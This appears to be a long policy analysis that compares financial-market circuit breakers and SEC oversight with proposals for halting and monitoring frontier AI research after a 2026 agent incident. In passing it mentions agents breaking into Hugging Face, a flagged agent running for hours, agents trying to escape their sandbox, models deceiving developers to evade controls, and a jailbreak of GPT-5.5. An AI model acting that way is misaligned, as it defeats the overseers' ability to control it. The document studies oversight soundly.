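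Legislators reacted at once to the OpenAI hack. On 23 July, the same day the original FRONTIER Act came out, a bipartisan group in the House unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

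The diagnosis was quick too. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in August, less than six weeks after the incident became public. SEC and CFTC staff had needed 147 days to explain the Flash Crash. The comparison somewhat favours METR, whose investigation was brief and concerned one company's agents, while the SEC had to combine records from many exchanges. Still, a slow diagnosis cannot explain why there was no new federal law by December.

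On 9 September OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass basic AI safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A week later a coalition of advocacy groups also asked the Senate to act, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). OpenAI spoke of working with other developers on industry-led standards, while the coalition wanted the government to set binding ones. The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Companies and advocates can agree that Congress should act but still disagree about who should write the rules, and that dispute takes time to settle.

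The White House relied on voluntary commitments. By 30 September, 69 days after the incident became public, six companies had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set the commitment's first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

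If they do, auditors will be in place 161 days after the incident became public, far sooner than under any of the bills. But the accord is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts voluntary rules as a temporary measure but warns against letting them replace enforceable law indefinitely. Much will depend on whether Congress uses what the auditors learn or treats their presence as a reason to stop legislating.

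California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 116 days after the incident became public, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit can punish a company and give its competitors a reason to be careful, but it is a slow way to stop a model because a court must first work out what the company should have done. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, but it was written mainly for worse events. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm such as death or injury, unless a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

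By early December, more than four months after the break-in, no new federal statute on frontier AI was in force. At an acceleration factor of 2, AI would have made as much progress in that period as it would have made in about nine months at the old rate. By comparison, the SEC approved its first trading halts 35 days after the Flash Crash. The damage at Hugging Face was small, which gave Congress less reason to hurry than a crash that frightened millions of investors. But officials who wait for a larger loss before acting will be relying on luck, because the incident also showed that a developer could lose control of its agents during an ordinary test.

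### Why the SEC could act in five weeks

The SEC's speed in 2010 depended on powers that Congress had given it long before. The SEC approves exchanges' rules and can also change them itself, suspend trading in a share or, in an extreme case, revoke the registration an exchange needs to operate. When Schapiro met the heads of the exchanges four days after the crash, they knew she could impose rules if they failed to agree.

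No federal official has that kind of power over frontier developers. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Trahan's complaint that no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". A company can train a model without registering with the federal government. Like the SEC's arrangement with the exchanges, the White House accord lets the industry develop its own standards, but no regulator has the legal power to reject them. In this respect AI officials are closer to the CFTC, which wanted to regulate trading firms that had never registered with it and took more than ten years to settle on three general principles.

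Congress created the SEC in June 1934, more than four and a half years after the crash of October 1929. If AI progress doubled in speed, a delay that long would span more than nine years of progress at the previous pace. The five-week response of 2010 relied on legal powers that already existed, so it is a poor guide to how fast a government can deal with a new kind of danger for the first time.

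That lesson applies to AI, because powers granted in advance remove the slowest stage of an emergency response in either field. The way the SEC gained authority over exchanges applies less well. An exchange deals with the public, so it cannot do much business without a regulator noticing, but a frontier developer can train a model and use it for months without anyone outside the company knowing. To reach the models that matter most for AI-accelerated research, a duty to register would have to begin when a developer trains a model or buys enough computing power for a very large training run.

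The SEC also knew what to require, because exchanges could already stop trading in a share and the dispute was about when they should. An AI regulator can order a company to stop using a model, but it would struggle to write a rule that made the model safe, since the British AI Security Institute knows of no method that reliably does so. Standing authority is therefore more useful for halting a model than for deciding when work on it may resume.

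One advantage for AI officials is that they have few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, while the SEC oversees thousands of firms. The institute suggests that, at this scale, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors. A team of a few hundred specialists could plausibly know each company well. The advantage will shrink if training dangerous models keeps getting cheaper and many more companies can afford it.

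### The case against broad powers

The federal government has already shown how far it can go without a new statute. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's client note, advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this before a release.

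The administration finished the framework by its deadline, about two months later, after showing a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was very fast, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers, safety advocates and US allies were still waiting to see the rules. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a licensing system in all but name. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

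Secrecy of this kind makes misuse easier. An official who can delay a profitable product without publishing the criteria can favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and a company that depends on the official's goodwill may be afraid to complain. Export controls raise a similar worry. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills's account, on a minor news site, is weak evidence for such a large step. If it is accurate, officials used an old power over foreign sales to act quickly on a safety problem, though export licences don't control what a model does inside the company that built it.

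Even officials with good intentions can use an emergency power badly. In September 2008, as banks were failing, the SEC acted within days to ban short selling, a way of profiting from a fall in share prices, in about 800 financial companies. That December, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits and the commission would not do it again.

The SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow is an example of what worries critics. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions. A company could therefore exceed a limit on one reasonable measure and comply on another, which would leave CAISI with much discretion. Supporters could reply that the agency can choose one measure and announce it in advance. That would make enforcement fairer, but it would also give companies a reason to train their models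 to appear to improve slowly on that measure.

Poor rules can also last. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' separate rules, which he considers costly and confusing. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but states could no longer try alternatives, and a mistake in the federal law would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

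Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them in place would fail. He recommended a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress could amend a law. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers will have a reason to be lenient, and someone in government will need the power to reject their work.

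A weak law can become entrenched as easily as an oppressive one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The draft set thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would have left the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that passing it could use up the political will for anything stronger. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below both thresholds. People who fear bad rules therefore have reason to examine the limits a bill puts on the government as closely as the powers it grants.

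The dangers of misuse and entrenchment are better reasons to make a standing power narrow than to have none, because officials without a suitable power may stretch an unsuitable one, as the Commerce Department did if Mills is right. A law could let the commerce secretary halt a specific model for a short period, require published reasons within days and let the company appeal to a court. The outline of the SAFE AI Act promises due process, but the actual protection would depend on the final wording.

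An expiry date would do the most to limit the harm from a mistaken AI halt. US law limits emergency orders like the SEC's short-selling ban to 30 days, and that mistaken ban ended in less than three weeks. Under the same limit, the government would have 30 days to find out what was wrong with an AI model and persuade a court to extend the halt. The company would lose a month of work on that model. If AI had doubled the speed of development, its competitors would make as much progress in that month as they used to make in two.

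## Whether circuit breakers work, and what one for AI research would need

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically, whereas an emergency order can take effect only after an official decides that something is wrong. This makes circuit breakers an attractive model for AI research, where events may soon move too fast for officials to judge each case in time. Financial markets have used them since 1988, with mixed results.

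### Three kinds of market halt

US exchanges can stop trading in the whole share market, in a single stock or in a futures contract.

| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, lower levels | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below its previous close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, top level | The index falls 20% below its previous close | Rest of the day |
| Price bands | A stock's price sticks at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
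| Futures pause | Waiting orders are about to set off a rapid price move | 5 seconds on 6 May 2010 |

The exchanges have repeatedly changed the levels that trigger market-wide trading halts, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges and trading firms. They introduced the halts after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day in October 1987, and set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points, which then equalled 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, falls of that many points became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the lower trigger to 350 points, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came after a fall of only 4.5%.

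The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the halts at 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and trading continued. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the lowest halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came just after that. The current levels date from 2012.

Each stock has its own price band. Under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint agreement on the bands, computers average a stock's price over the past five minutes and block trades too far above or below that average. The limit is 5% for most large companies and 10% for smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares. With a 5% limit, shares that have averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price reaches the edge of the band and the orders there do not clear within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

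The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has a much shorter pause for futures. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. The exchange's computers check whether the waiting orders would set off such a cascade and, if so, pause trading before it happens.

On 6 May 2010 the futures price began to recover after a five-second pause in trading, even though the large selling program was still running. Buyers apparently needed only a moment to notice that the price was low, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case.

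### How the halts have performed

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker halted US share trading four times in ten days. On 16 March the index reached the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading on their main exchanges. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that prices became steadier from second to second after reopening, and concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm.

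The index fell further after the halt on all four days, to 12% below its previous close on 16 March. The pandemic had made companies worth less, so these falls do not count against the halts. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Hui Chen, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was less convinced. In an article by MIT Sloan, he asked whether the market had needed to be paused so often during a major economic shock.

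Price bands performed worse on 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply in the morning. They triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange.

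Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the holdings were not yet trading, so traders struggled to tell what many funds were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opened some stocks partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the summary of the SEC staff's findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that holds Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though Nasdaq had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of people willing to take the other side.

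NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, let a halted fund reopen only within a narrow price range. SEC staff concluded that this rule slowed the rebound and may have caused more delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The market-wide halt never began because the index used Friday's closing price for stocks that had not yet opened on their main exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it was down 7.8%. With current prices, the index would have crossed the 7% threshold for a halt.

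The exchanges then repaired the price bands in stages, as the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes. In 2016 they changed how computers set a stock's first reference price of the day, and the number of pauses dropped significantly. From November 2017, nobody could resume trading in a halted stock until its main exchange had held an auction. If the auction was delayed, the exchange gradually widened the range of prices it would accept.

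The last repair removed the double-width bands that had applied for the first 15 minutes of the day. More than a fifth of all pauses and near-pauses had come in the five minutes after those bands narrowed. The change took effect on 24 February 2020, four and a half years after the failure and two weeks before the first halt of the pandemic. Even a rule that is already in force can take years to fix.

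The bands appear to have helped. SEC economists found that, depending on the method they used, the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the simpler single-stock halts of 2010 had. Trading pauses triggered by the bands were still common in the March 2020 crisis, when more than 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges hit at least one, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

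### Why a halt can hasten the fall it is meant to stop

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. After a turbulent 2015, regulators introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January 2016, the rule's first day, the index fell 5%, and it was down 7% within seven minutes of trading resuming. It reached both levels again on 7 January, and the whole session was over in half an hour, as Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) recount in an early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

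Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model of Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), it arises even when investors do not panic.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a share will eventually pay. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a little each time the price slips and keep enough to repay their loans. Once trading stops they can't sell, and bad news could leave them owing more than their shares are worth. They therefore have to sell shares to clear their debt by the time the halt begins. Only the pessimists are left to buy, so the price at the moment of the halt must fall to their valuation.

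Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. Without halts, the price is roughly the average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the share trades at about $99. At the moment of a halt it must trade at $90, however few pessimists there are, so the halt lowers the price by about $9. The effect is largest when pessimists are scarce. If they owned half the wealth, the usual price would be about $95 and the halt would lower it by only about $5.

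The optimists expect this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Prices swing more as they approach it, and a halt becomes more likely than the news alone would make it. A regulator who sets the threshold using records from a time without halts will underestimate how often prices will reach it, and may set it too close to normal prices.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that data support their model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) describes a small group of stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the Chinese halts failed to steady the market and delayed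 price adjustment.

In the United States, by contrast, the WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group saw no magnet effect either. It noted that the index fell just over 6% on 11 March but did not reach 7%, and that prices kept falling after the 7% halts but the decline never reached 13%. The evidence from 11 March is weak, because the index went on to fall 7% on the four other days when it fell that far. Either a magnet effect or the pandemic could explain those further falls.

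Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. China's two levels were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell once the first halt ended. In the US halts of October 1997, the second trigger was also close to the first, and prices reached it 24 minutes after trading resumed. In 2020, by contrast, a US halt lasted 15 minutes and the next level was six percentage points away. Short halts and widely spaced levels give investors less reason to rush to sell. Another remedy, suggested in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, is to trigger a halt when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a certain level.

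Investors sell early because they fear being stuck with their shares during a halt, whereas AI developers would rush because they feared being unable to use their best models. If a law halted research once models reached a certain capability, a company close to that level would want to do as much research as possible first. It could also split a large improvement into several small ones so that none of them triggered a halt. Longer halts would make both more tempting.

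### Measuring the trigger and setting the level

A market halt depends on a quantity that computers measure in real time and a threshold that everyone knows in advance. People have to obey the halt wherever trading takes place, and they need a rule for starting again.

AI research has no equivalent of a share index that updates every second. METR's estimate of the acceleration factor took months to produce and depended heavily on its assumptions, so nobody could base an automatic halt on it. An index based on released models would also leave out the newer models developers were already using internally, the same defect that stopped the market-wide halt from working in August 2015.

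Single events are easier to detect than rates of progress. The company's own machines can record when a training run ends, when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, or when an agent tries to leave the isolated computer system it is supposed to work in.

The halt most like an exchange's is therefore the smallest, which stops a single group of agents. The company controls the computers, so a program can cut an agent off within seconds. An automatic stop could have prevented most of the delay in the incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a flagged agent kept running for hours. Stopping one run for an hour does little harm, so the company could tolerate quite a few false alarms.

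Halting a whole company's research is much more expensive, so the level that triggers the halt matters more. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

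Acting on expectations makes sense when safeguards take time to prepare. The Chicago exchange's computers also act on a prediction when they stop trading before a cascade. But they calculate it from orders investors have already placed, so anyone with the same data and formula would get the same answer. Anthropic's staff had to use their judgement, so another company could look at similar evidence and decide that it had not met the threshold. An outsider would find it hard to prove that company wrong.

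The threshold would also have to change over time. If it were set in fixed units, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power, it would go out of date as the 1988 point levels did, and probably sooner. The exchanges went through four sets of levels in 24 years. They learned from halting too early in 1997 and from not halting in 2010, and both mistakes did little harm. An AI regulator can't count on a threshold that is too high doing so little harm. It would be safer to begin with a low threshold and a short halt, and to raise the threshold if the halts prove unnecessary.

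### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

Anthropic has begun a small experiment of this kind. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that the wait could grow over time. The wait starts when training ends, so the company doesn't need to measure acceleration to know when the rule applies.

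The pledge's wording leaves room for dispute. Häggström quotes it as covering research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but a tool that finds errors in training data can help make a model both safer and more capable. Developers save working copies of a model during training, and a wait that starts when training ends may not cover the use of those copies.

Nobody can compel Anthropic to keep the pledge, and it can end its experiment at any time. By contrast, SEC-approved rules require the exchanges to stop trading when the index falls 7%. Anthropic could at least avoid Knight Capital's mistake of setting a limit that no program enforced. It could program its computers to block requests to use the new model for capabilities research, and let the evaluators it has brought in check the records.

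Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that no incident prompted the delay.

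Commenters on that post asked how anyone could tell a deliberate delay from a natural gap between training runs, since the company could be using the time and chips to finish models it had already pretrained. One replied that an employee would probably speak out if such a public statement were false. That offers some protection, but an exchange can show that it has stopped trading without relying on whistleblowers.

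The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The gain is small because researchers would keep working during the delay and should have better methods by the time training begins in January. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

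The 14-day wait would do more than the training delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. In the same model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait interrupts the feedback loop each time a better model appears, whereas the training delay happens once and leaves the rest of the research running. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for the whole industry, would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

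Those figures come from wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumptions about the longer wait generous. He assumes it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. A rule that covered only significantly better models would gain less. Häggström supposes six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the critical level. Six waits add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

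### Starting again

The failures of August 2015 were partly failures to restart trading, and restarting AI research would be harder. A market recovers partly because buyers who had withdrawn have time to check their data and return, and an auction then sets a price at which people will trade. A dangerous model does not become safer because a company leaves it alone for two weeks. Somebody has to find the fault, correct it and show that the correction worked, and there is still no reliable method for doing this.

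A fixed waiting period requires no such proof, because it ends on a set date whatever the tests have found. Nobody can keep the company waiting indefinitely, but the wait might end while a serious problem remains. Amodei would let a qualified government agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially. The agency would then have to judge whether the model was safe. It might keep extending the wait out of caution, and a court hearing an appeal would be no better able to judge the model's safety.

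Lifland proposes a restart rule that depends on politics as well as on safety. He wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This rule gives everyone a reason to negotiate, but it could also restart the research with no agreement in place and the safety problem unsolved.

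### Rivals who do not halt

In March 2020 the futures exchange was not connected to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 futures and related contracts were traded during these delays. That did little damage, since the other exchanges had stopped and the futures exchange soon followed.

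A gap in coverage would matter far more in AI research, where a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a US law required a 60- to 90-day wait, all the American companies would slow down together, and their order might not change much. Measured by the later of Lifland's milestones, however, the law would set them back three and a half to five months. That would erase about 30% to 80% of a 6- to 12-month lead over China, unless China slowed down too.

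A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason not to stop. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If those estimates are right, stopping alone makes the outcome worse. But several companies could believe the same about themselves, and all would then keep racing even if each wanted the whole industry to slow down.

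AI companies could agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product could violate US antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

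Executives who separately say in public that AI should slow down have not necessarily agreed to anything, but a detailed pact on when each company would stop training would be much more exposed to antitrust challenges. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this issue. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let the largest developers use safety as an excuse to keep prices up or shut out smaller competitors.

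Stock exchanges compete with each other, but they can jointly decide when all of them will stop trading because the SEC supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply even to commission rates fixed by the exchange's members, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. That left the SEC to protect the public from collusion. AI developers have no such supervisor, so they can't simply copy the exchanges' joint halts. Of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe, a pause required by law would be the safest from an antitrust suit, since the companies would be obeying an order instead of making an agreement with each other.

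### What nobody can cancel

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. This hurt some traders, because a firm that had bought a share very cheaply and resold it could have its purchase cancelled and still owe the share. But the cancellations undid most of the damage. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. The SEC notes that price bands have since reduced the need for cancellations by blocking many bad trades before they happen.

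AI developers can undo much less. A company can delete a model's weights, or lock them away, while the only copies are on its own computers. If others have downloaded or stolen the model, the company can't get those copies back. Even if no copy has leaked, the researchers still know how they built it, and rivals who hear that something is possible will look for their own way to do it. Once the company has used the model to help design a successor, deleting the model doesn't remove its contribution to that successor. A halt is therefore most useful before one of these steps, just as a price band stops a trade before it goes through.

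A pause also buys time for testing and security work, which is the best reply to people who dismiss it because it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Two weeks may be enough for evaluators to find a serious flaw in a model before thousands of copies of it start working on the next one. Six extra weeks of security work could leave the weights better protected against theft when the new model arrives, even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway. Estimates of how long a measure postpones dangerous capabilities leave out both benefits.

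How long a wait testers need depends on what they have to do. Running a prepared set of tests may take a few days, but reading what agents have done, interviewing staff and following up on odd results takes longer. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days to produce its assessment of the company's acceleration, so a 90-day wait would allow an outside examination of that depth, but a 14-day wait would not.

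## What overseers can see

Officials took 147 days to explain the Flash Crash. They spent much of that time collecting records, because no single record covered all the orders in US shares. Each exchange kept its own, and brokers separately kept their customers' instructions. An investigator who wanted to trace one firm's trading over one afternoon had to request data from many companies and then match the records.

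The SEC's usual tool was the "blue sheet", a request to brokers for trading records. These records listed completed trades but left out the time of each trade and all cancelled orders, so they were little help in working out who had acted first in a market that collapsed within minutes.

### Repairing the market's records

In July 2011 the SEC adopted a rule on large traders, meaning anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. Each must register and receives an identification number. Brokers attach the number to the trader's transactions, record the time of each one, and give the records to the SEC by the next morning if it asks. In 1990, after the 1987 crash, Congress had given the SEC the power to require this, but the SEC didn't use it for 21 years. It proposed rules twice in the 1990s and adopted neither.

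The SEC's next repair was quick and cheap. In January 2013 it began using MIDAS, the Market Information Data Analytics System, which Tradeworx, a trading technology company, supplied for about $2.5 million a year. MIDAS collected about a billion records a day from the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. Staff no longer had to spend months assembling the order records of a single afternoon. But the feeds do not name the firm behind an order, so staff could not use MIDAS to identify who had placed it.

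To learn that, regulators needed an audit trail, a record of every order and trade that they could use to reconstruct events. The SEC proposed one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the crash and in July 2012 ordered the exchanges to build it. It follows each order in US shares and options from the broker who receives it, through every change and every exchange, until it trades or someone cancels it. Brokers sent their first reports in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

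Most of the delay came from arguments about the design and trouble with the contractor. The exchanges had to agree on a joint plan, which the SEC approved only in November 2016. They hired Thesys, a company related to the supplier of MIDAS, and missed the starting date a year later. In 2019 they replaced Thesys with a subsidiary of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Full customer information did not arrive until 2024.

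The SEC estimated in 2010 that its original design, which required real-time reporting, would cost the industry about $4 billion to build and $2.1 billion a year to run. It then dropped that requirement and let firms report by 8 a.m. the next day. Its 2016 estimates for the revised system were $2.4 billion and $1.7 billion. Those sums include the firms' own computers and staff. Planners in 2016 expected the central database alone to cost roughly $50 million a year, but its 2025 budget was nearly $250 million.

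A database that links trades to people also raised fears about privacy and theft. The SEC dropped the requirement to report Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted firms from reporting individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators now see a code for each of these investors and have to ask the broker who the person is. Opponents have also sued, arguing that the database is an unconstitutional search.

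The exchanges and brokers also haven't settled who should pay for the audit trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for dividing the cost, partly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. By then the SEC was reconsidering the system's scope and cost. At the start of 2026 the audit trail was operating, but its future was uncertain.

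MIDAS was running more than seven years before the audit trail and cost about 1% as much per year as the central database. The comparison favors MIDAS because it is used for easier questions, but it is still a good reason for an AI regulator to start with a few figures it can get soon. The audit trail's cost is a weaker guide to what an AI regulator would spend, because the regulator would be dealing with about five American frontier developers and would not need to put events in order to the millisecond.

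### What investigators missed about Navinder Sarao

British police arrested Navinder Sarao on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash that US authorities said he had contributed to. He traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. According to the charges, his program placed large orders to sell slightly above the market price and moved them away whenever the price came near. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing.

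On the day of the crash, his orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. The program changed them over 19,000 times, and he then cancelled them a few minutes before the price reached its lowest point. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the crash using a list of trades, which does not include orders that never traded. The official report of September 2010 included a count of the offers waiting in the market, but it did not mention that one man had placed so many of them. A trader studying old order data later noticed the pattern and reported it to the CFTC.

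Sarao kept trading in the meantime. The authorities put his total profits at about $40 million. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, so better data might not have prevented it. But with better data, regulators could have considered spoofing while they were writing their new rules instead of years afterwards.

The exchange had the records of his orders and had questioned him about his trading before the crash. Spoofing became an explicit offence only in July 2010, so in May investigators had less reason to look for it. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have exposed him either, because it covers shares and options, which the SEC oversees, but not the futures he traded, which the CFTC oversees. An AI regulator could repeat these mistakes by collecting data on released models while the important events happen inside the companies, or by receiving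 the right data but having nobody to study it.

### Models at work before the public sees them

The public usually learns about an AI model when its developer releases it. By then, as Brinsa points out, the model may already have been helping staff build its successor. Suppose a developer uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, an outsider who judges by the latest release is behind by as much progress as used to take eight months.

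Developers never release some models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2". Even a released model can do more inside the company than outside. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that developers run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. That figure is a loose guess, but an agent with more computing power can try many more approaches to a problem, so a test of the public product may understate what the company can do with the same model.

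Governments have mostly relied on testing models shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this does not manage the risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous before its release. The tests also depend on the developer's timetable. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards on any subject. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, so outsiders had to rely on the company's statement.

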